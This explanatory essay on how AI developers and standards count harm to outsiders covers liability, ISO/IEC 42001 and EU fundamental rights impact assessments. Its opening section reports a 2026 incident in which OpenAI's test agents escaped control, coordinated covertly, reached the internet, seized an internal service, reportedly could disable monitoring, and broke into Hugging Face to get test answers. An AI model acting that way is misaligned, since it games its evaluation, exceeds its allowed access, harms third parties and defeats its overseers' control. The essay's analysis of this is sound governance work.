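The events of July 2026 tested these arrangements on real victims. The models that escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were working as agents, using software tools over long periods with little human direction. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal prototype that the company never meant to release did most of this.

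Hugging Face suffered most. Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of its live systems, took passwords and similar credentials, and downloaded four private code collections. They also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Other victims had even less to do with OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first statement that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, with login details they had found exposed online. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of affected services directly, leaving each service to tell the account holder.

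OpenAI had several chances to stop this before the attack on Hugging Face began. In late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same kind of cyber test, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, and told its maker about the flaw the next day. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

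Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack first, stopped it and announced it publicly on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not compare evidence with Hugging Face until 20 July, after another internal alert, and then concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In its first statement, OpenAI stressed that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, whereas California alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The technical report partly supports both accounts, since OpenAI noticed a problem by itself but needed Hugging Face's help to identify it.

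The conduct closely matched the loss of control that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers, but the harm was far too small for either of the company's frameworks. If Hugging Face and the other victims lost $20 million (an invented figure), that would be 2% of the $1 billion in the Frontier Governance Framework and 0.01% of the $200 billion that the Preparedness Framework implies.

It also mattered that the prototype was unreleased. Below the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for release but not for development, and the Frontier Governance Framework covers models inside the company only "in some cases". Most of OpenAI's published safeguards were therefore for released models, although people outside the company were exposed to the prototype.

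### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed in August, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. By then OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

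These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI doesn't limit its precautions to harms above its severity bar. The pauses also served OpenAI's own interests, because the agents had broken into its research systems too.

A less conspicuous change, a 30-minute limit on investigating serious alarms, may matter more to outsiders. If responders can't show within that time that an alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. In June, the staff on call let a suspicious test continue. Under the new rule, staff have to justify continuing, which favours people who might be harmed and can't see what is happening inside the company. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

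OpenAI also committed to deciding in advance who is responsible for "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". This is the closest it comes to a duty to tell the victims, although OpenAI would still judge when notification is appropriate. As for remedy, OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave the company access to OpenAI's models to strengthen its defences. None of the five actions listed in the July statement is a payment to Hugging Face, its customers or the people whose accounts the agents used.

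### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous and ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public, alleging that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

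No court has ruled on any of this yet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quoted OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as replying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

Bonta relies on two general areas of law. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the state can act on harms far below SB 53's threshold. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office also argued that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's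 experiments.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total would depend on how the court counted violations. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion.

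The people whose systems the agents entered might receive little of this money. California is asking for restitution, which Xinhua describes as the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly. The money Hugging Face spent on its investigation never went to OpenAI, so Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover it.

Boone reported that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over allegations that include harm to children and dangerous medical advice to adults. The harm to the man with chest pain is the kind of injury to an individual user that these suits allege.

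### Liability and what a company can afford to pay

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm to others, is the main way other people's losses become the developer's own. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay the hypothetical $20 million, a $5 million precaution that would have prevented the break-in would look cheap even to a manager who cared only about profit.

Liability has advantages over a published framework. A court can award damages even if the company hadn't foreseen the danger and written a threshold for it. Injured people can bring a claim without the developer's permission and receive compensation if they win. The developer can also choose its own precautions, which is useful because it usually knows more about its models than a regulator does. Legal investigations can uncover facts that a company hasn't volunteered, as the state's figure of more than 80 incidents suggests.

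The main weakness of liability is that the harm can exceed what the company is able to pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. If the developer can pay only $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million, a twentieth as much. If the disaster happened, the victims would recover five cents for each dollar lost.

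The difference affects which safeguards are worth buying. A safeguard that cost $200 million and halved the chance of the disaster would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million, but the developer's by only $25 million. It would clearly be worthwhile for society, but a developer that looked only at its own liability would not buy it.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, because insurers facing larger payouts would charge careless companies higher premiums. But the safeguard would pay for itself only if the company and its insurers could together cover $400 billion, since 0.0005 × $400 billion = $200 million. Few insurers would want to cover that much for a risk with no track record.

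The calculation leaves out other reasons for caution. Managers don't want to destroy their company, and most don't want to cause deaths. But bankruptcy costs the company the same whether the damage is $60 billion or $1 trillion, so the company has no financial reason to take more care to prevent the larger harm.

Liability has other problems that don't depend on the size of the harm. A victim has to show that the model caused the injury, which is difficult if a criminal used it and left few traces. A lawsuit can take years, and money can't bring back someone who has died. The threat of being sued can also make a company less open. In his complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer might decide to write less down. But California is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly failed to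 disclose, so staying silent is legally risky too.

Liability therefore works best for harms like the break-in, where investigators could trace the attack and the company could afford to pay for the damage. It works worst for the pandemics and large attacks that frontier frameworks mainly cover, which is a strong reason to require precautions before release instead of relying on damages afterwards. The case of the 200 people who died after separate conversations falls between these, because OpenAI could afford to compensate every family, but each family would first have to find out that a chatbot had played a part.

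## How ISO/IEC 42001 separates risk assessment from impact assessment

A company that follows the standard ISO/IEC 42001 has to look for harms from its AI systems before anybody complains. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The standard, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), contains two separate procedures. In a risk assessment, the company rates AI risks against its own criteria and objectives. In an impact assessment, it examines what an AI system may do to individuals, groups and society.

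### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like those that exist for quality and information security. It covers the policies, objectives and processes through which a company manages AI. The company has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, carry out both a risk assessment and an impact assessment, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy for a medical chatbot or a maximum number of injuries.

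To be certified, a company has outside auditors check that it meets these requirements. The certificate is fair evidence that somebody at the company has the job of thinking about harm and that records of this work exist, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the company's products cause, because two companies can follow the same process and accept very different risks.

The company also decides which of its activities the management system covers. A developer with a chatbot, a coding agent and an unreleased research model could seek a certificate for the chatbot alone. That certificate would not cover a prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The standard requires the company to document the scope, and a reader would need that document to know what a certificate covers. A developer that only says it "draws on" ISO/IEC 42001 gives outsiders less assurance, since no auditor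 has to confirm the claim.

### Risk assessment and risk treatment

Before it assesses anything, the company must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Clause 6.1.2 then requires a risk assessment with roughly these steps:

1. The company identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". A risk can be good or bad here, as in ISO's general guideline.
2. It assesses what would follow if each risk came true.
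3. It estimates how likely that is, where it can, and settles on a level of risk.
4. It compares the level with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment.

Under clause 8.2, the company repeats this at planned intervals and whenever it proposes or undergoes a significant change.

In risk treatment (clause 6.1.3), the company decides what to do about the ranked risks. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical edition of the standard, lists 38 controls in Annex A, and the company must check its choices against them. A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as testing before release or a channel for complaints. The company can leave out controls if it justifies doing so in writing. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains. Clause 8.3 requires the company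 to carry out the plan, verify that it works, and revise it if it doesn't.

As at OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who would suffer the residual risk have no part in accepting it.

### Whose losses the risk assessment counts

Some guides to ISO/IEC 42001 include individuals and society in both the risk assessment and the impact assessment. One is the Cloud Security Alliance article *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), by the assessment firm Schellman. A common simplification limits the risk assessment to the organisation and the impact assessment to everyone else.

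The standard's text supports Schellman's reading. In the second step above, the company must assess "consequences to the organization, individuals and societies", so a company that left injured people out of its risk assessment would not be following the standard. A mapping by NIST, the US standards agency, also supports this reading. It matches NIST's AI guidance to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and places the likelihood and size of impacts under both the risk assessment clause and the guidance on impact assessment.

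The simplification is partly true because of the first step. The company identifies its risks by asking what could help or hinder its AI objectives, so a harm that affects no objective may never reach the second step. Suppose the maker of the chatbot used by the man with chest pain has only one objective, that 95% of users rate their answers as helpful. Someone who has just been told he only has indigestion might well rate the answer as helpful, in which case the mistake would not hinder that objective.

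ISO/IEC 42001 allows a broader approach. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without the words "on objectives", and a note allows a company to use the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is based on harm. The company could also adopt "no user comes to harm through medical advice" as an objective. But both steps are optional, and the clause on identifying risks still refers to objectives whichever definition the company uses.

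### The impact assessment

For the impact assessment, clause 6.1.4 requires the company to determine what an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, taking account of the technical and social setting and local law. This assessment doesn't depend on the company having chosen the right objectives. Clause 8.4 requires the company to repeat it at planned intervals and when proposing significant changes.

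Four controls in Annex A.5 add detail to the impact assessment requirement. They call for an assessment process, records kept for a defined period, an assessment of effects on individuals and groups, and an assessment of effects on society. A company may be able to justify leaving out a control, but it can't leave out the impact assessment, because the main clauses require it.

Under the accompanying guidance, companies should consider whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, or their human rights. The areas to consider also include financial consequences, fairness and accessibility, and companies should account for the particular needs of children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers. The guidance sets no minimum severity, so it covers both damage to one person's heart and a wrongly refused benefit.

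| | Risk assessment | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The company's AI objectives | The system's deployment, use and foreseeable misuse |
| Whose losses count | The organisation, individuals and societies | Individuals, groups and societies |
| Likelihood | Required where applicable | Suggested in the guidance |
| Result | Ranked risks, compared with the company's criteria | A documented account of consequences |
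| What follows | Risk treatment | The company considers the results in its risk assessment |

The two assessments therefore differ mainly in where they start and what the company must do with the result. The last row matters most to the people affected. If the impact assessment finds a harm that the company would have missed by starting from its objectives, the company must consider that harm in the risk assessment, where it can lead to treatment. But the company only has to "consider" the harm, so it has probably met the requirement if it looks at the harm, rates it as acceptable and records why.

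The two procedures can also overlap almost completely. The guidance suggests that an impact assessment might have its own stages of analysis, evaluation and treatment, which would make it a second risk assessment with a different starting point. ISO/IEC 23894, a separate guide to managing AI risk, describes how a company can analyse effects on itself, on individuals and on societies in a single process. Using separate forms matters less than having someone start from the people affected rather than from the company's goals.

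The privacy standard ISO/IEC 27557 (ISO/IEC, 2022) similarly distinguishes the impact of data processing on a person from consequences for the organisation, such as a damaged reputation. It also covers events that hurt the organisation without hurting any individual. An impact assessment is most needed in the reverse case, when people suffer and the organisation loses nothing.

### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

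ISO/IEC 42001 covers impact assessment in one short clause and a few pages of guidance. In May 2025, ISO and IEC published a 39-page guide to conducting these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. It has sections on setting thresholds for sensitive uses, on people whom a system directly affects, and on benefits, harms and failures, along with a taxonomy of harms and a template. ISO recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release.

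The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives more detail on timing and staffing. A company should reconsider its assessment if the system's data, performance, users or surroundings change, and do so before making the change. It can use a short screening version to decide which systems need a full assessment, if it documents what it means by "high-risk". The draft lists labour representatives among the possible contributors, alongside engineers, lawyers and sales staff.

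The guide is optional, so a company can hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 without following it. The draft also lists the company's own "risk appetite" and its competitive landscape among the factors that may shape the assessment process. A company willing to take large risks could therefore assess other people's losses less thoroughly.

### How one certified company did it

Schellman's article describes the assessments done by StackAware, a certified company that uses OpenAI's models. The risk assessment included cybersecurity, political bias and copyright infringement. The impact assessment covered effects far beyond the company, noting that automatic transcription could give the public better access to trials, that impostors could imitate officials' voices, and that training GPT-3 had evaporated an estimated 700,000 litres of fresh water.

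Most of StackAware's treatment decisions mainly reduced its own exposure. The company dealt with the uncertainty over copyright partly by relying on OpenAI's promise to cover some litigation costs. This moved a possible bill to OpenAI but did not help authors whose work a model had copied. StackAware also accepted the risk that data could leak between OpenAI's customers, because it was too small to negotiate a separate system. It weighed the danger that AI could eliminate whole occupations against its "extremely limited manpower" and its need to work quickly.

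StackAware's case shows that an impact assessment can list serious harms to other people while the treatment plan mostly deals with the company's own problems. StackAware did take steps to keep sensitive information out of training data, and a small customer can do very little about OpenAI's water use or the future of work.

### A hiring tool in both assessments

An invented example illustrates the difference. A retailer receives 40,000 job applications a year and uses an AI tool to choose 4,000 people to interview. The retailer's AI objectives are to fill vacancies faster and keep legal costs down. The tool has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with a career gap of more than a year.

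Five thousand applicants have such a gap. If the tool ignored gaps, about 500 of them (10%) would get an interview, but it picks only 250. The other 250 interviews go to people without gaps, so the retailer still conducts 4,000 interviews and fills its vacancies on time.

| Event | Entry in the risk assessment | Entry in the impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The tool marks down career gaps | Two legal claims a year, costing $40,000 in total; lost interviews, if the retailer notices them | 250 people lose an interview, many of them parents, carers or people who have been ill |
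| The tool works so well that the retailer dismisses 12 recruiters | A gain, since hiring is faster | 12 people lose their jobs |
| The tool breaks down for two days | Vacancies stay open longer | Applicants wait slightly longer |
| A competitor copies the tool's scoring method | A lost advantage | Almost none |
| Other local employers buy the same tool | Possibly no entry, since no objective suffers | The same people may fail to get interviews anywhere in town |
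| Applicants' data leaks | Fines and a damaged reputation | Fraud, and exposure of private medical details |

The recruiters' dismissal is the oddest entry because it is a success in one column and a harm in the other. The tool's spread to other employers is the easiest to miss, because no single retailer causes the whole problem and none loses money by it.

The retailer's criteria determine what happens to the 250 applicants. Suppose it accepts any risk that costs less than $100,000 a year. The claims cost $40,000, so the retailer could accept the risk and keep the tool as it is, as long as it had assessed and considered the effect on applicants and a manager had approved. Suppose it then adds a second criterion, that no group's interview rate may fall below 80% of the rate for everybody else. Applicants with career gaps have a rate of 250 ÷ 5,000 = 5%, and the others have a rate of 3,750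 ÷ 35,000 = 10.7%. The first rate is 47% of the second, so the risk is unacceptable and the retailer has to treat it, for instance by removing career gaps from the score.

An auditor could probably certify the retailer in either case. ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria but lets the company set their level, and that decision matters most to the applicants.

The applicants also have little chance to influence that decision. The guidance recommends that companies consult experts "where necessary", such as researchers, subject specialists and users, but the users of a hiring tool are the recruiters. The retailer should evaluate the expectations of people whose personal data it processes, including applicants, but it can do this without speaking to any of them. One of the Annex A controls is a way for outsiders to report harm, but an applicant who receives a standard rejection email may not know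 that a tool was used. The retailer also decides who sees the results of the impact assessment.

### Where the frontier frameworks fit

Frontier frameworks mostly protect the public, as an impact assessment does, but the company sets the criteria, ranks the dangers and accepts the remaining risk, as in a risk assessment. Such company control is not unique to risk assessment, since companies also set their own thresholds when they assess impacts under ISO/IEC 42005.

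The larger difference is in which harms are assessed. Impact assessors start with a system and consider what it might do to anyone, so the 250 lost interviews belong in their assessment. Developers using a frontier framework start with a short list of catastrophes and check whether the model could contribute to one, so those following OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have no reason to look at career gaps.

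A framework such as OpenAI's, however, is more definite about what must follow a bad result, because it requires safeguards and halts. Under ISO/IEC 42001, no assessment result requires a company to stop a release. A company could find that its model gives expert help with nerve agents, decide that the risk is acceptable by its own criteria, and perhaps keep its certificate. When a framework's thresholds are public, outsiders can at least object.

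It is also unclear whether an impact assessment would catch the nerve agent. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 defines foreseeable misuse as something that can result from the predictable behaviour of "intended users", a term that hardly covers terrorists, and gives elderly people and children as examples. The definition comes from product safety, where a typical worry is a toddler swallowing a battery. Under the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001, companies should analyse how people could misuse AI to harm society. This partly fills the gap, but the guidance has nothing like the frontier frameworks' detailed accounts of attackers and their skills.

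An assessment that depends on a system's setting is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The retailer knows who applies for its jobs, but the developer of the model inside the hiring tool may not know that the tool exists. Ziosi and colleagues raise this problem in their Oxford-led comparison of frameworks and risk standards. They suggest that developers could learn about outside uses through contracts and post-release monitoring, and point out that a developer knows the setting well when its own staff use a model.

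### What the frameworks could take from risk standards

Ziosi and colleagues left ISO/IEC 42001 out of their comparison because it covers a whole management system, of which risk management is only one part. They compared the frameworks mainly with ISO 31000, Guide 51 and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. Several of the differences they found affect whose harm a developer notices.

Under the risk standards, criteria should refer to consequences and likelihood, and high-risk industries often put numbers on both. Aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Frontier frameworks set capability thresholds but rarely explain how a test result translates into a probability of harm, so it is unclear whether two thresholds with the same label represent the same danger. A High rating for cyberattacks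 might correspond to a very different number of expected deaths among the public than a High rating for biological weapons.

The risk standards also give outsiders a larger role, at least in their wording. Under ISO 31000, a search for risks should cover possible effects on individuals, communities and vulnerable groups, and the final evaluation should consider actual and perceived consequences for people outside the organisation. Consultation means asking for feedback that is expected to influence the decision.

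Frontier frameworks are ahead of general risk standards in other ways. Ziosi and colleagues credit them with early-warning tests that trigger deeper ones, stress tests by outsiders, channels for reporting serious incidents, and staged releases, all of which are rare in the standards. Developers can also revise a framework in weeks, whereas ISO reviews its standards about every five years. The memo recommends combining the two approaches. That would make the frameworks more systematic, but it wouldn't by itself make them cover smaller harms.

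### Why the EU wants different standards

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has made the broadest criticism of standards built around organisations. Its brief concerns the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has requested, assessed and published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it has met the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). If such a standard mainly protected the company's objectives, a hiring tool could pass while leaving job applicants with little protection.

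JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* argues that existing international work tends to focus on risks to an organisation's objectives, and that there are "fundamental differences" between managing those risks and addressing risks to individuals. The JRC wants standards that start from health, safety and fundamental rights, cover the product as well as the company that makes it, and require testing against suitable measures and thresholds. It also says a document containing only recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity, so guides such as ISO/IEC 42005 and 23894 would not be enough on their own.

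The JRC's first criticism is somewhat too strong when applied to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires companies to assess consequences for individuals twice. Its other points are stronger, because a certificate covers a company's processes and the company picks its own criteria. The JRC has reason to worry about cases like the retailer that accepted 250 lost interviews because they cost it only $40,000.

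Better European standards would still have little direct effect on frontier models, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems and excludes the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The new standards should apply to a hiring tool that uses a frontier model, but not to the developer's decision to release that model.

The standards have also been slow to arrive. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the JRC was reporting delays in 2024, when committee members struggled to agree on what the new documents should cover. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) records, which made it a European standard but not a harmonised one. In February 2026, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported on efforts to involve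 more groups in developing the AI Act standards.

Part of the difficulty is that the committee's job is unusual. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) note in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that Europe had never before used harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. Deciding how far a hiring tool may disadvantage people who have been ill is a legal and political judgement, unlike specifying how hot a kettle's handle may get, which an engineer can do. Galvagna (2023) concluded that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make such judgements. A complaint to the European Ombudsman raised similar concerns about the committee's transparency and the range of experts on it.

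CEN and CENELEC have responded to at least the first problem. According to the certification company Nemko Digital, they signed an agreement in January 2026 with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which now advises the committee. The agency can contribute knowledge of discrimination law that engineers lack, but its advice can't provide the legitimacy that Galvagna found missing, because job applicants still have no vote on how much unfairness a standard should allow.

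## How fundamental rights impact assessments count harm

Human rights specialists were ranking business harms by their effects on people well before AI standards existed. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should find out how its business may harm people's rights, prevent or reduce that harm, and help remedy any harm it causes. It can do this within its ordinary risk management, but only if it considers risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as risks to the business. By this standard, the retailer with the hiring tool was wrong to judge lost interviews only by what they cost the business.

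The principles are not a treaty and create no new legal duties, but others have built on them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) traces their influence on the EU AI Act.

### Scale, scope and remediability

Under the Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is for a person who suffers it), its scope (how many people suffer it) and its remediability (how far a harmed person can be restored to their previous position). *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) follows practitioners in the field by adding likelihood, which is separate from severity, as a fourth factor. A company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible.

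Suppose a city uses an AI tool to decide how many hours of home care its disabled residents receive. In one year the tool's errors have these effects (all figures invented):

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Remediability | Care lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision letters arrive two weeks late | Worry | 9,000 people | Nearly complete | None |
| People get two hours a week too few until they win an appeal after 26 weeks | Missed meals and baths | 400 people | The city can restore the hours, but not the lost half-year | 400 × 2 × 26 = 20,800 hours |
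| People who can't turn over or clear their airways lose eight hours of care a night for three weeks | Possible death | 4 people | None, if somebody dies | 4 × 56 × 3 = 672 hours |

A manager who ranked the harms by number of people affected would start with the letters. Ranking by hours of care lost would put the 400 first, since they lost about 31 times as much care as the four. Under the severity test, the four come first because they could die, and no appeal could reverse that. Their small number counts against them only on scope.

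Keeping likelihood separate also helps prevent the harm to the four people from being overlooked. If the night-care error had a 1 in 50 chance of happening in a given year, the expected number of people affected would be 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08, which would look negligible next to 400. But assessors still have to consider likelihood at some point, since almost any system could conceivably kill somebody.

The test has no rule for weighing the three factors against each other, so somebody still has to judge whether 40,000 people with too few hours would outrank the four. The test ranks harms only by urgency, so the city still has to help the 400.

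OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also considers whether harm is irreversible, but only for dangers that meet its severity threshold. Under the UN test, a harm can count even if it has few victims. An engineered pandemic would still rank highest, because it is about as bad as possible on all three factors. A developer that adopted the test would therefore keep its current list of catastrophes but also have to consider many smaller harms.

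Some methods for assessing AI systems now follow the same logic. Mantelero wrote his note to advise EU-funded researchers, and it isn't official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reported in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method has assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. The ban on averaging is important because an average can make a tool look fairly safe when it seriously threatens one right. If the city scored its tool 1 out of 4 for each of the risks to privacy, free expression and property, and 4 for the risk to life, the average would be 1.75.

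### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act makes a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. It concerns high-risk systems in areas the Act lists, such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services. Two groups have to carry out the assessment:

- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, for all the listed areas except critical infrastructure;
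- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

The city belongs to the first group. The retailer is a private company filling ordinary jobs, so it belongs to neither group, and Article 27 does not require it to assess how the tool could harm its 250 applicants. A public hospital using the same hiring tool would have to do the assessment.

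The deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system. *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the amended article, lists six elements of the assessment.

| Required element | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | A social worker visits and takes notes, and the tool proposes weekly hours |
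| How long and how often | For three years, at each new application and yearly review |
| The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Disabled residents, relatives who give unpaid care, care workers |
| The specific risks of harm to them, given the provider's information | Too few hours for people whose condition varies; loss of night care |
| Human oversight | A social worker must approve every cut |
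| What happens if the risks come true, including internal governance and complaints | Old hours continue during an appeal; a named manager reviews complaints weekly |

The order of the third and fourth elements matters because the city identifies the people affected before asking what could happen to them. Once it has listed "relatives who give unpaid care", it can't easily overlook the daughter who gives up her job because her father lost his care hours.

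The city then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and sends it the completed questionnaire. Authorities can waive the notification in certain exceptional cases. If any of the six elements changes, the city must update its assessment. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one done by the provider, the company that developed the system. This saves work, but an assessment from a city that settles appeals in a week would be a poor guide for a city that takes six months.

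Article 27 sets no minimum severity for harm, so harm to the four people who need night care counts. It also sets no upper limit on risk, so the city could describe the danger to them accurately, set up a complaints line, notify the regulator and go ahead, though other parts of the Act or discrimination law might stop it. The article doesn't require the city to speak to any disabled residents. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticised the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards and called for active public participation.

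### Data protection assessments and the official template

European law already requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The city would probably need both assessments, and much of their content would overlap. Since July 2026, Article 27 has allowed deployers to refer to or copy any sections of the data protection assessment that already meet one of its requirements.

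EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital and human rights groups including Amnesty International and Access Now, accepts that this can avoid duplication, but the groups fear that deployers will claim the data protection assessment covers everything and skip the rest. In their experience, most organisations concentrate on data security, even though a good data protection assessment should consider all fundamental rights. Some harms also don't come from personal data. The city could encrypt every file, delete its records on time, and still have a tool that proposes too little care for people with multiple sclerosis.

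Much of how these assessments count harm will depend on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to produce. The European Commission invited comments on a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers who want to start earlier can use other models. Mantelero (2024) set out the key elements of a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through five phases and includes a questionnaire. Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, offers a free program that rates the risk to each affected right on four levels, as Rijo (2026) reported in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

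### The move to December 2027

Almost nobody has had to complete an Article 27 assessment yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it, along with the other main duties for the listed high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028. The amending law took effect six days before the original start date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

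In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and national regulators were both late, which made compliance more expensive than they had expected. They also insist that the changes don't lower the level of protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms the problem with regulators, finding that only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their official contact points. A city in another country might have completed its assessment and had nobody to send it to. The Forum also considers the amendments targeted, since they left the Act's core obligations unchanged.

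EDRi and its partners wanted the European Parliament to reject the law. They argue that the delay leaves people without safeguards while public services and employers adopt more AI, and that guidance and properly funded regulators would have dealt with the practical problems. They also object that the delay rewards companies for selling systems before the deadline.

An exemption for older systems lends some support to that last objection. A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption existed before, but the later date extends it to more systems. It also covers further copies of the same model. A bank that first adopts a credit-scoring system in 2029 might therefore owe its applicants no assessment if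 the vendor sold the first copy in 2027 and hasn't significantly redesigned the system since.

The lack of standards is a better reason to delay the duties of companies that build high-risk systems than those of deployers. The city can work out whom its care decisions affect without a technical standard, but it needs the provider's information about the tool's limits, and the provider's duty to supply this has moved to the same date. The city can still do an assessment voluntarily in the meantime.

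### Why the duty doesn't reach model developers

Article 27 does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic as model developers. If the city's tool runs on a frontier model, only the city has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, not the model's developer or the company that built the tool. The man with chest pain isn't covered either, because he used a general chatbot at home rather than one provided through a public service.

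Some information must pass between the three. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier about the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The rules are looser for a developer whose general AI system someone else turns into a high-risk one. The developer normally has to cooperate and disclose known limitations, but it can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may convert the system for high-risk use, even if it has not studied that use.

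This division of labour also hides harms that add up across deployers. If 500 cities used the same flawed tool, each might record four people at risk of losing night care, but none would have to calculate the total of 2,000. The model's developer might never hear of the flaw, though it could perhaps correct it for every city.

### Two routes in the EU Code of Practice

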